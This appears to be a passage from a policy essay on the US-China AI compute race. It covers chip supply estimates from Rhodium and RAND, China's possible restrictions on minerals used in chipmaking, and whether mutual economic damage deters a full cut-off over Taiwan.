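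RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* made a similar argument about computing power in May 2025. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but said the larger American stock of chips would matter more. Chinese models were still months behind at the end of the year, so the American lead in models lasted longer than RAND predicted.

The lead could also grow. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates that computing power in the United States in 2027 would be 6 times what is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Strict enforcement against smuggling and rented chips, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise that to 12 times. By 2030 it would be 17 times if China struggled to make its own chips, or 5 times if Chinese production grew quickly.

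Capri accepts that Asian factories make most of the hardware, but thinks Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to use this against the United States because they want to keep their earnings. That is probably right, but a Chinese blockade could stop Taiwan's exports even if Taiwan wanted to keep selling. Capri's argument is therefore strongest in peacetime, when the United States can keep adding chips.

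### Can China interrupt the inputs?

Critics of American confidence point out that a lead in computing power depends on constant deliveries. China can slow those deliveries by delaying export licences for a few materials, even without better chips. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, finds that China has already used mineral controls to seek concessions from Washington and to punish other countries. The 2025 truce is the best example.

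Rhodium Group warns that China could respond to the MATCH Act by restricting tungsten, molybdenum, magnets or other inputs to chipmaking equipment. It also argues that China's restrictions on germanium could stall data centre construction by limiting the supply of optical fibre. The germanium threat is less convincing because each server rack needs so little of it, and molybdenum is a weak threat to the United States, which exports it. Indium phosphide and magnets for chipmaking machines are more serious concerns, and a magnet made for a particular machine is hard to smuggle.

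China has only partly shown that it can carry out this threat. Its earlier controls hurt carmakers more than AI companies, and the growth of AI computing power didn't visibly slow. A complete embargo would be much harder to withstand, because buyers would have fewer ways around it.

### Would mutual damage deter both sides?

If each side can seriously harm the other, both have a reason to stop short of a complete cut-off. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine, rather than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, might deter the next war over Taiwan. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Washington use American dependence on Taiwan to build a business case for stability there, including with Beijing.

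Recent behaviour is consistent with deterrence. Both governments backed down in 2025, and each still has controls it could tighten. Rhodium Group said in a December study that it expected Washington's policy to remain muddled, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

Deterrence seems to work better against a complete break than against smaller steps, such as the American rule on rented chips, which did not end the truce. A series of such steps could add up to a large cut-off. Leaders may also accept heavy economic losses for something they value more, as Britain and Germany did in 1914 when they went to war despite their extensive trade.

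The damage each side can do will also change as American mineral reserves and Chinese chipmaking tools make a cut-off easier to bear. If one country becomes less vulnerable much sooner than the other, it will have less reason to avoid a cut-off. Some American officials and companies think AI systems may soon be able to develop their successors without human help. If that gave the leading country a lasting advantage, delaying a rival by even a few months could matter a great deal, and either government might accept much greater losses to do so.

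### What evidence would settle it?

Delivery records would help show whether China can disrupt the AI supply chain. If Beijing withheld indium phosphide or magnets for six months and chip deliveries stayed on trend, the American lead would look secure. If machines or data centres instead fell months behind schedule for lack of them, the critics would have a much stronger case. Companies such as TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML could help answer the question sooner by disclosing how many weeks' supply of each material they hold and how long they would need to approve another supplier.

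The MATCH Act could test deterrence. If it becomes law and the administration strictly limits servicing, China will have to choose between carrying out its threats and accepting the damage. It could respond simply by letting its suspensions of mineral controls expire in January.

Restraint alone wouldn't prove that deterrence works. The United States might hold back because Nvidia wants Chinese sales, and China might hold back because its exporters need customers. Researchers would need records of what officials feared when they decided, or interviews like those in Dylan's study of the ASML talks.
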